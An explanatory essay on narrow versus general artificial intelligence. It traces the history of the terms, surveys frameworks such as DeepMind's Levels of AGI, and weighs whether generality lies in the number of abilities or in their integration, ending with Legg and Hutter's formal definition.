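# Narrow and General Artificial Intelligence: Is General Intelligence the Number of Abilities or Their Integration?

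## What people mean by narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is competent at one task, or at a small fixed set of tasks, however well it does them. General AI, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is competent at most kinds of cognitive task, including new ones. Most people in the field would accept roughly that contrast. They disagree about how demanding the standard for general AI should be, and about whether a system is general because it has a great many abilities or because its abilities work together and help one another.

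### Deep Blue and the General Problem Solver

The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM engineers built. In May 1997 it beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could do nothing else. Its builders had given it the rules of chess, special hardware for searching chess positions and a great deal of chess knowledge, none of which would have let it play draughts or write a letter.

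Forty years earlier, some of the founders of AI had hoped for the opposite sort of machine. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the General Problem Solver. The program split a goal into subgoals, and split those again until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player must move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, the largest cannot move until the two above it are out of the way, so moving those two to the spare peg becomes a subgoal. To do that, the program must first move the smallest disk, which it can do right away.

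The General Problem Solver was designed to be general, but its abilities were fairly narrow. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and sums such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel grant that any mind probably needs something like its procedure for planning, but they object that the program learned nothing and was too rigid to cope with much beyond puzzles.

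Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, but they did not. According to Wang's (2007) online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence*, most of the field turned to specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved hard. By the time of Deep Blue, "AI" in practice meant narrow AI.

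### Where the terms came from

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "narrow AI" as the opposite of "strong AI", according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud, who was worried about arms races, used it for systems that could take over from people in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and would reason with general knowledge, but they would not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain.

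Few people noticed. A few years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI "in its own sense", as he put it in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001.

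Goertzel liked that "artificial general intelligence" echoed the "g factor", the single dimension psychologists use to summarise what people's scores on different mental tests share. He was less happy with the word "general", because no real system will be totally general. Similarly, Wang says that AGI researchers wanted a machine with the potential to solve a problem in any domain, given suitable experience, and that they are often misread as wanting one that solves every problem.

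### Strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Three related terms are often confused with general AI, and "strong AI" probably causes the most confusion. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. His thesis is about what goes on inside a machine, whereas general AI is about what a machine can do. A system might do every cognitive task a person can and understand nothing in Searle's sense, and a mouse presumably has a mind but can do few of those tasks.

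"Human-level AI" refers to a degree of skill, which a system can have in only one task. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, distinguishes skill from generality by noting that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. People are also an odd standard for generality. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social situation, which suggests that a good part of human intelligence is specialised.

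Superintelligence means performance better than any human's across a wide range of tasks. In theory, this is well beyond AGI, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence or a conscious machine.

Even careful authors differ a good deal on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. OpenAI's charter requires systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most "economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including one that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. A single system could meet the first definition and fall far short of the third, so the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived mean little without a stated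 definition.

### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

The best-known attempt to bring order to this comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, went through nine existing definitions and concluded that two quantities needed separating. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Crossing the two gives a grid, with examples as of September 2023:

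| Level | Performance | Narrow | General |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | – | calculator software | people doing piecework through a website |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | none yet |
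| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is superintelligence) |

The percentiles above level 1 refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English prose is people fluent in English. A system in the general column is rated by the minimum level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level but were worse at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports this rating as "Competent" narrow AI, the cell that Morris and colleagues used only for the models' better tasks.

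The grid makes it easy to explain why Deep Blue and ChatGPT are such different achievements, but it is weaker on generality than on performance. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. They also include two different requirements in the general column, a wide range of tasks and the ability to learn new skills. One can count the tasks a system performs, but a system with a very long list of abilities could in principle be unable to learn new ones.

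### Five degrees of generality

A second objection is that the grid has six rows and only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, build on it but insist that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Above a null level, G.0, for a system that can do no task in any domain, they propose five:

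- G.1, single speciality: the system masters one task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its capabilities even to closely related domains.
- G.2, task domain mastery: it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domains: it works across domains that call on different cognitive capabilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4, majority of task domains: it works across most domains of human cognitive tasks.
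- G.5, fully general: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

They rate AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, at G.1, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. This seems an improvement on the grid, which puts an early chatbot in the same column as a hypothetical superintelligence. But the objection is a little unfair to the definition behind the grid, which already allows for degrees because a range of tasks can be wider or narrower.

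The ladder also has a gap, because only G.1 mentions transfer and the levels from G.2 upwards are defined by the number of domains. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, mastered chess, shogi and Go with the same learning method, which looks like G.2. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the system couldn't use anything it had learned about chess when playing Go. Whether AlphaZero is one system at G.2 or three at G.1 depends on whether generality means covering several games or transferring learning between them.

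### Language models and benchmarks

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, made the old contrast much harder to apply. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers start with a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word) in passages from an enormous collection of writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more probable. After a very large number of repetitions, the model can write by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems.

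Judged by its original training objective, a language model is about as narrow as a system can be, because its one task is to predict the next word. But the text it predicts contains almost everything people write down. Predicting the next word of a French sentence that follows its English original requires the ability to translate, and continuing a half-finished proof requires some mathematics. Musser says the task demands grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to an open-ended set of other tasks. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of the time already were AGI. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth is not enough if the system is unreliable at much of what it attempts.

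A language model is narrow in what its developers first trained it to do and broad in what people can use it for. Deep Blue was narrow in both respects, so nobody had to choose which one should determine whether a system counts as narrow or general.

Developers of current AI systems wrap the model in a harness, software that controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what it can do. The harness may let the model run a calculator or search the web. Burnell and colleagues think testers should evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit the awkward consequence that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

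Most such testing uses benchmarks to compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. Researchers often take good scores across several benchmarks as evidence of general intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that such scores measure skill, and that a system can gain skill from enough training data without gaining any general capacity to reason.

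### Five senses of "general"

A phone with a chess engine, a translator and a route planner does all three tasks better than a person who plays a fair game of chess, gets by in a second language and can find the way across town with a map. Most people would still call the person more generally intelligent, and they could mean at least five things by that.

*Number* is how many abilities a system has, whether or not they are connected. The phone and the person tie on these three tasks, and the owner can raise the phone's count by installing another app. Morris and colleagues measure something close to this, but they count only abilities above a set level of performance.

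*Balance* is how even the abilities are, with none close to zero. The phone looks well balanced on a list of three abilities. If the list also includes "follow a joke" or "comfort a child", the phone scores zero on those, while the person does not. Whether a system counts as balanced therefore depends on which abilities are listed. Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and learning, and expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one of them will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

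A *common factor* is statistical. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise a good deal about them. By contrast, the quality of a phone's translator indicates almost nothing about the quality of its chess engine, although a more expensive phone may run both faster. Unlike the other four senses, this one describes a population, because finding a correlation requires comparing many people or many phones.

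*Combination* means using several abilities on one task, with each drawing on the others' results. Suppose a chess tournament abroad sends out its schedule in Polish. The person reads that the first round starts at ten, works out which train to catch, and decides to prepare a quiet opening because the journey will be tiring. The phone has every component skill, but its owner has to move each result from one app to the next. Pennachin and Goertzel had combination in mind when they required an AGI to use its general and specialised capabilities together, "in a unified way". Burnell and colleagues include two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, for a similar reason.

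*Transfer* means that learning one task makes a different task easier to learn or do. Someone who knows Spanish will learn Portuguese faster than someone who doesn't, and a chess player has a head start at shogi. But updating a phone's chess engine doesn't change its translator. How far transfer extends has to be tested, in people as well as in machines. Chess practice may not improve map reading, for example.

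*Integration* consists of combination and transfer, and a system can have one without the other. If a programmer connected the three apps through a language model that read the Polish schedule, passed the starting time to the route planner and got an opening from the chess engine, the phone could handle the tournament by itself. It would then combine its abilities on that task, but a better chess engine would still not improve its Polish.

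## The argument that a collection of abilities is not general intelligence

Some researchers in AI and psychology think that an intelligence is general because it can combine and transfer its abilities, and that no list of separate abilities, however long, amounts to general intelligence. On this integration view, what a system can do depends on how it organises its abilities as well as on which ones it has. Most tasks outside a laboratory draw on several abilities at once. There are far too many possible combinations for anyone to build each one by hand, and tasks keep arising that no designer foresaw. Proponents conclude that a system competent at most cognitive tasks needs a general way to combine its abilities and to use what it learned on one task for another.

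### Newell's missing control structure

The point about organisation goes back at least to Allen Newell's commentary on the papers at a psychology symposium, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973). He found the papers excellent but also distressing. He listed 59 phenomena that experimenters had discovered, such as the way people rotate an image in their heads, and 24 either/or questions that psychologists asked, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. He could not see how thirty more years of the same work, with another hundred phenomena and another forty questions, would add up to an account of how a person thinks.

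Newell thought part of the problem was that psychologists ignored what programmers call control structure. A programming language has primitive operations, such as addition or taking a sine, and rules that determine which operation comes next, given the results so far. Someone who has only the list of operations cannot tell what sequences of them are possible, or how long they would take. Newell thought psychologists had been collecting operations and then improvising a new control structure for each experiment, so another explanation of how people did a task was always possible.

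Newell was criticizing psychologists' theories. He thought AI was doing better, because new programs could do what their predecessors did and more. His paper therefore supports the integration view only indirectly. But a machine's abilities are operations too, and a list of them does not show what the machine can do with several at once.

One of Newell's remedies was a single program that would do many different laboratory tasks, taking instructions for each as a human volunteer does. He suggested a standard intelligence test as a possible target. According to a 2015 post about the paper on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win*, he later pursued the idea with Soar, a system he presented as a unified theory of cognition and worked on until his death in 1992. Soar handles all its tasks through the same cycle. It stores its long-term knowledge as if-then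 rules, and when the rules do not settle what to do next, it creates a subgoal, works on it, and stores the result as a new rule so that it does not get stuck in the same place again.

### Brachman, Cassimatis and the integration problem

Ronald Brachman thought that AI researchers had developed a similar problem. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, his presidential address to AI's main American association, Brachman (2006) complained that a once unified field had split into specialities, such as vision and planning, whose researchers had little contact with each other and little reason to talk. He argued that the split was more damaging than it looked because intelligent behaviour comes from components that are not intelligent in isolation, and a field made up of specialities has nobody to study how those components interact.

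This is partly a complaint about conferences, but its premise about intelligence is relevant here. Ten years earlier, Randall Davis, another president of the same association, had stressed something rather different. He titled his address *What Are Intelligence?* because he had concluded that intelligence is many things. Researchers had variously treated it as a branch of logic and as a natural phenomenon for psychologists to study. The two presidents' views are compatible, since many different things can still have to work together. But going from "intelligence has many parts" to "the connections matter most" requires a further argument.

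The cognitive scientist Nicholas Cassimatis supplied part of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, which asks how a system of relatively unintelligent parts, such as neurons or transistors, can behave intelligently. Part of the puzzle is what he calls the integration problem. People solve problems that require logic, memory and estimates of probability together, yet the best computer models of each work in completely different ways. A logic program manipulates sentences that are true or false, while a probability program adjusts numbers that stand for degrees of belief. An engineer can have each program send its finished answers to the other, but these often arrive too late. For example, someone who hears "I saw the man with the telescope" and can see that the man is carrying one uses that sight to work out the grammar, before any grammatical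 analysis is finished.

Cassimatis compares the study of intelligence to the study of flight. A scientist could predict how fast a bird flaps its wings at every flying speed and still not know how it stays up, whereas the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew without flapping its wings. Similarly, psychologists could spend decades building accurate models of memory, grammar and algebra without explaining how a person holds a conversation.

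Cassimatis, Erik Mueller and Patrick Winston edited a special issue of AI Magazine (2006) on reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems. Pat Langley's article in it defended cognitive architectures such as Soar, which are designs for a whole mind. Unlike a set of programs that exchange messages, the parts of an architecture all share the same memories and ways of representing knowledge, so a decision about one part constrains the rest.

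Cassimatis went further in the same issue, arguing that a fairly small set of mechanisms, properly connected, might be enough for all of human-level intelligence. Human brains evolved before aeroplanes and parliaments existed, so he reasoned that people must think about those using mechanisms that evolved for something else, probably for handling physical objects and other people. To demonstrate this, he wrote a program that worked out the grammar of sentences using only mechanisms from a model of how infants reason about objects, though one grammar program is weak evidence for so broad a claim. If he is right, sharing mechanisms should produce transfer as well as combination.

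None of these architectures became general. Large language models got much further, even though their developers trained a single network on an enormous amount of text and never wrote down a control structure for thought. This is serious evidence against the idea that engineers have to design a mind's organisation by hand. But organisation may still matter, because training may have produced some.

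### A cake for a guest with a nut allergy

Suppose a cook wants to bake an almond cake from a recipe written in Italian for a guest who is allergic to nuts. The cook has to translate the recipe, know some kitchen chemistry, plan the afternoon and remember a few things about the guest. Now suppose each job is done by a separate program that is excellent at it, but the programs can't share results.

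| Step | Result it needs from another step | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translate the recipe | the guest's allergy | "Amaretto" is the same word in English, so a correct translation gives no warning that the liqueur may contain almonds |
| Replace the almond flour | the translated ingredients and the allergy | The program picks hazelnut flour, which bakes very like almond flour and could put the guest in hospital |
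| Adjust the chemistry | the chosen substitute and the rest of the recipe | Sunflower-seed flour is safe for this guest, but it reacts with the baking soda and the cake turns green |
| Plan the afternoon | the shopping list and, again, the allergy | The plan has the cook grind sunflower seeds in a grinder that still has almond dust in it |

Every program here would do well on a test of its own ability. The translation is correct, and hazelnut flour is a sensible choice for anyone who can eat it. The mistakes come from what each program was missing, and a tester who examined the four programs separately would not find them.

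Running the programs in a fixed sequence, with each passing its output to the next, would prevent some of the mistakes. It would not solve the problem of the grinder, which comes up only when someone plans the afternoon. Later results must also be able to change earlier choices. If the shop has no ready-ground seeds, the cook must choose a different substitute, perhaps wheat flour with extra butter, and then check the chemistry again.

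The example was chosen so that the steps depend on one another, but many tasks are easier to split into independent steps. If the guest had no allergy, the cook could translate the recipe, forget the Italian and start baking. The integration view depends on most worthwhile tasks being more like the allergy case. That seems plausible, but Newell, Brachman and Cassimatis asserted or illustrated it without measuring it.

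A chatbot of 2026 uses a single network, not a set of separate programs, to read the Italian, supply information about sunflower seeds and draw up the plan. It could therefore use all these abilities together, but experiments are needed to show whether it combines skills as reliably as it performs them singly.

### How fast the combinations multiply

A designer might think of programming each useful combination separately. With n abilities there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is manageable. But the cake needed four abilities, and the number of sets containing two or more is 2^n − n − 1. (Each ability is either in a set or out of it, which gives 2^n sets, and the formula leaves out the empty set and the n sets with a single member.)

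| Abilities | Pairs | Sets of two or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,793 |

Each new ability roughly doubles the number in the last column. Counting the order in which abilities are used raises it further, because a task that uses ten abilities once each could in principle use them in 3,628,800 different orders.

Most of these combinations are probably useless, so the figures are an upper limit on how many a system needs to handle. But there are still too many to write a special program for each one, or to test each one. A system that handles a large share of them must use a method that works for combinations in general.

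However, the figures are less of a problem for a system of separate parts than they appear. If thirty programs all read and write a common format, they need only thirty connections, one each. The format can be ordinary language, as in the phone from the previous section whose apps communicated through a language model.

The connections do not provide a way to choose what to send. The cook may know hundreds of things about the guest, including where she works and that she hates jazz, but only one or two of them matter for the cake. Cassimatis calls this the relevance problem. People often find the right piece of knowledge among the enormous amount they have in less than a second, and he could not point to a model that explained how.

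### Bees, beavers and the map of a town

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, focus on how a mind gains new abilities rather than on a fixed set of them. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human who watches them can learn to do both. They compare the chess computer Deep Blue to the bee because it was superb at the one thing its builders prepared it for. Humans, by contrast, have walked on the Moon, although their ancestors never had to cope with a vacuum.

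An animal born with both the bee's instinct for building hives and the beaver's instinct for building dams would be no better than a bee at learning a third skill. Adding more instincts would not change this. A person who has learned to build both hives and dams can also learn bricklaying, and can use one skill to help with another, for example by sealing a leaky dam with beeswax.

The comparison establishes that having many skills is different from being able to acquire them. It is much weaker evidence about how people acquire skills, which might involve one powerful learning mechanism or many modest ones. It also probably exaggerates how sharply humans differ from other animals, since many animals learn by watching one another.

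*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* gives an everyday example of what the mechanism might be like. The web page, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the example, two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can get to places she has never been, find a way round rush-hour traffic and even design another town's streets better than Alice could.

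A town with 100 destinations has 9,900 one-way routes between them, and Beth's one map covers them all. If the council closes a bridge, Alice has to relearn every route that crossed it, while Beth makes one change to her map and applies it to all those routes, which is an example of transfer. Soares and Yudkowsky admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so the story illustrates what such a theory would have to explain.

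In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), Boris Kriuk applies a similar distinction to language models. He grants that greater scale has given them tremendous coverage, but he calls the result "broader narrow intelligence" because people still have to choose the prompts and training settings, and because a model cannot change its own structure to suit a problem, such as by becoming a decision tree when one would work better. This last demand is too strict, because a system can use a decision tree without becoming one. A doctor can draw one on paper, and a language model with the right harness can write one as a program and run it.

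### Minsky, Drexler and patchwork AGI

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that the power of a mind came from the variety of its parts and not from a single principle. His 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind made of many small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to be intelligent. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents. One of these, Add, switches on Find, Get and Put. None of these agents has a concept of a tower, but together they build one.

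Eric Drexler made an engineering version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each with a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Together, these services could eventually do everything people want done, though none would be a general agent. New tasks could be handled too, because developing new services is itself a service that AI can provide.

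More recently, Nenad Tomašev and others described a "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), in which general capability might emerge from a network of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent were general. Companies already sell AI agents ranging from highly specific automated workflows to general-purpose assistants. Tomašev and his co-authors expect the emergence of general capability to depend heavily on shared standards that let agents exchange messages and use tools, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. They also expect that if agents remain expensive to deploy, people will connect fewer of them and general intelligence will emerge later.

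These writers are surely right that integration need not happen within one person or program. No employee of an aircraft manufacturer could build an airliner alone, but the company builds them. Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires one unified mind has to explain why the company does not count as generally intelligent.

But none of them thinks that a collection of parts is enough, and Brachman could have agreed with nearly all of what they say about connecting the parts. Minsky's agents produce intelligence only when joined "in certain very special ways". Tomašev and his co-authors write that agents that cannot communicate would remain isolated systems, however skilled they are, and that the spread of communication standards may matter as much as the skills themselves.

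A patchwork of specialized agents has more trouble with transfer, because agents can easily send each other facts, but skills are much harder to send. If the agent that reads X-rays gets better at noticing faint shadows, the agent that inspects aircraft wings for cracks doesn't improve until somebody trains it too. Drexler would answer that the network learns by building new services. This is a good answer if existing services make new ones easier to build; otherwise the network is only adding separate abilities.

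### Combining as one more ability

Someone who thinks that generality depends on the number of abilities can accept everything so far and count combining as another ability. If a system with n abilities must also combine them, then combining is ability n + 1, and testers can try to measure it like any other. Burnell and colleagues already do something like this when they include problem solving among their ten faculties.

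Newell's remarks on programming languages suggest part of a reply. Adding an operation to a list does not settle when to use it. Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but will not accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as another premise, that these premises lead to it. The tortoise then demands a further premise stating that the enlarged set leads to the conclusion, and the demands never end. At some point a reasoner has to apply a rule instead of adding it as another premise.

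Combining can be counted as an ability even if it performs no task by itself, but it is an unusual one because so many tasks depend on it. A system that loses its Italian fails at tasks that need Italian, but if a system with ten abilities can no longer combine them, it fails on all 1,013 sets in the table above while keeping its ten separate scores. The number of abilities therefore doesn't explain much, because this one matters more to joint tasks than all the others.

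A better version of the reply denies that there is a single ability to combine other abilities. Perhaps combining a picture with a text is one skill and combining a proof with a plan is another, and systems learn each separately through practice. If so, these skills only add to the list of abilities, and generality may be a matter of number after all. This is an empirical question that depends on whether practice with some combinations helps a system with new ones.

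### Chilson and Schwitzgebel on strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that general intelligence is one capacity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. On their account, that breadth need not come from a single underlying capacity. They note that human vision is extremely sophisticated, but it is not at all clear that it belongs in the same construct as the ability to solve verbal puzzles.

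Proponents of this argument also doubt that generality can be measured on a single scale. To produce one score, a tester would have to divide up all possible tasks, weight them and add up the results. Someone else could weight them differently, with equal justification, and get a very different ranking. Humans do well on the usual lists of tasks partly because humans write them and leave out abilities that dolphins might include, such as communicating by echolocation.

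Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", a mixture of strengths and weaknesses unlike the human one. An image classifier may label thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics treat such errors as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which would look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Similarly, failing once to combine abilities in a test of integration does not show that a system cannot combine them.

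Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop their account from the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who criticises the assumption that AI will progress in a single sequence from narrow systems to human-level ones to superintelligence. Schneider calls recent chatbots "savant systems" because they are far better than people at some things and worse at others that people find basic. But her description of general intelligence is closer to the integration view than theirs is. In a passage they quote, she writes that general intelligences "integrate material across perceptual and topical domains" and respond flexibly to new situations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the range of goals but do not require this integration.

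An advantage of their definition is that it doesn't depend on how an intelligence works. If an alien used a method without any integration to reach every goal that a human can, it would be stubborn to deny that the alien had general intelligence. Such a method is hard to find, though. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation would satisfy the definition, but a situation with just 300 yes/no features has about 2 × 10^90 variants, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system of feasible size needs to work with far fewer entries than there are situations, as Beth does with her map.

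The two sides are therefore mostly answering different questions. Breadth of goals describes well what a general intelligence achieves, and integration is a hypothesis about how it does so. The hypothesis does not require the single scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel attack, because a system could integrate its language with its mathematics very well and with its vision badly. But if general intelligence is defined as whatever integrates abilities, Chilson and Schwitzgebel have the stronger argument.

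### LeCun's denial that any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in people or in anything else. His argument compares the number of possible visual tasks with the number of possible brains. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is simply on or off, the eye can send N = 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A very simple visual task would be to answer yes or no to each pattern, and there are 2^N such tasks. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections between neurons. Even if each takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^M possible brains, where M has only 16 digits and N has 301,030. People can therefore learn only a tiny fraction of the possible visual tasks, and it does not feel that way because they never notice the rest. The no-free-lunch theorems are a related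 result about learning algorithms.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion with less mathematics. People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, or that humans can train themselves for "any" task, from medicine to plumbing. The paper accepts that the ordinary person's range is remarkable but denies that it is general. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, whose brains evolved for survival in the physical world, not for chess. On this view, humans are specialists who adapt well within their speciality.

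All this refutes the claim that humans could learn to do everything, but few people seem to make that claim. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, and claim only that it is much more widely applicable than that of other animals. *If Anyone Builds It* has an example that fits this weaker claim. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale cannot fly, but humans have designed machines that carry them faster than falcons and deeper than whales.

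LeCun's count also gives every task equal weight. Nearly all of his 2^N visual tasks consist of arbitrary answers to random speckle, with no pattern to learn, so being unable to do them is no great handicap. The rest of his objection is still useful, because it requires people who talk about general intelligence to name the tasks they mean. Until they do, supporters of the integration view have no good answer to the question "general over what?" They can, however, accept the word "specialised" without much difficulty, because a specialist that adapts quickly to new work within a very large speciality is transferring what it has learned.

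### What the integration view has to claim

To answer these replies, defenders of the integration view must restate it as a causal claim. The claim is that, to be competent at a wide and changing range of the tasks people care about, a system of realistic size must be able to use its abilities jointly and carry learning from one task to another. The abilities may be in one network or spread across a thousand agents. They need not all be equally well connected, and no single number has to summarise them.

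In this form the view can be tested. It implies that two systems with the same score on every separate ability may still differ considerably on tasks that combine several abilities, and that the system that does better on those tasks should usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. If the separate scores predicted performance on both kinds of task, the view would be wrong, because the number and balance of abilities would be enough to explain general intelligence. A system that kept doing well on new kinds of task, even though learning one never helped it with another, would also be evidence against the view.

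The connected phone apps combined their abilities without transferring learning between them. If combination and transfer often occur separately, "integration" refers to two different things, and those who define general intelligence as integration have to decide which one they mean.

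## Mathematical definitions of general intelligence

A formula for general intelligence has to specify which tasks count and how much each one matters. Under some formulas, a system can raise its score just by adding abilities, while others require it to learn new ones from little information.

### Two sorters with the same score

Suppose a tester gives two systems ten sorting tasks, such as separating ripe fruit from unripe or real invoices from fakes. Each task has 100 yes-or-no items, and a guess is right half the time. The first system is a rulebook in which a programmer wrote one rule for each task, and each rule is right 90% of the time. The second system is a learner that starts every task without a rule. It guesses on the first twenty items, receives the correct answer after each, and is right 90% of the time from then on.

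Testing only the last 80 items of each task will show no difference between the rulebook and the learner. On an eleventh task, though, the rulebook does no better than chance, while the learner reaches 90% again after twenty examples. Most people would probably call the learner more generally intelligent, but only some of the formulas give it a higher score.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

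Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then define each part mathematically. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

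The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history of observations, rewards and actions;
- μ is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never total more than 1;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment;
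- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of about one in a thousand. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, its weight would be about 10^−301.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, because adding 2 each time is the simplest rule that fits. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it is more complicated and gives 58 as the fifth.

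This weighting gives narrow systems very low scores. Deep Blue gets nearly all the available reward at chess, which has a tiny weight, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and picks that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The basic learner would be very bad at chess, but it has the higher Υ because it gets some reward in many simple environments.

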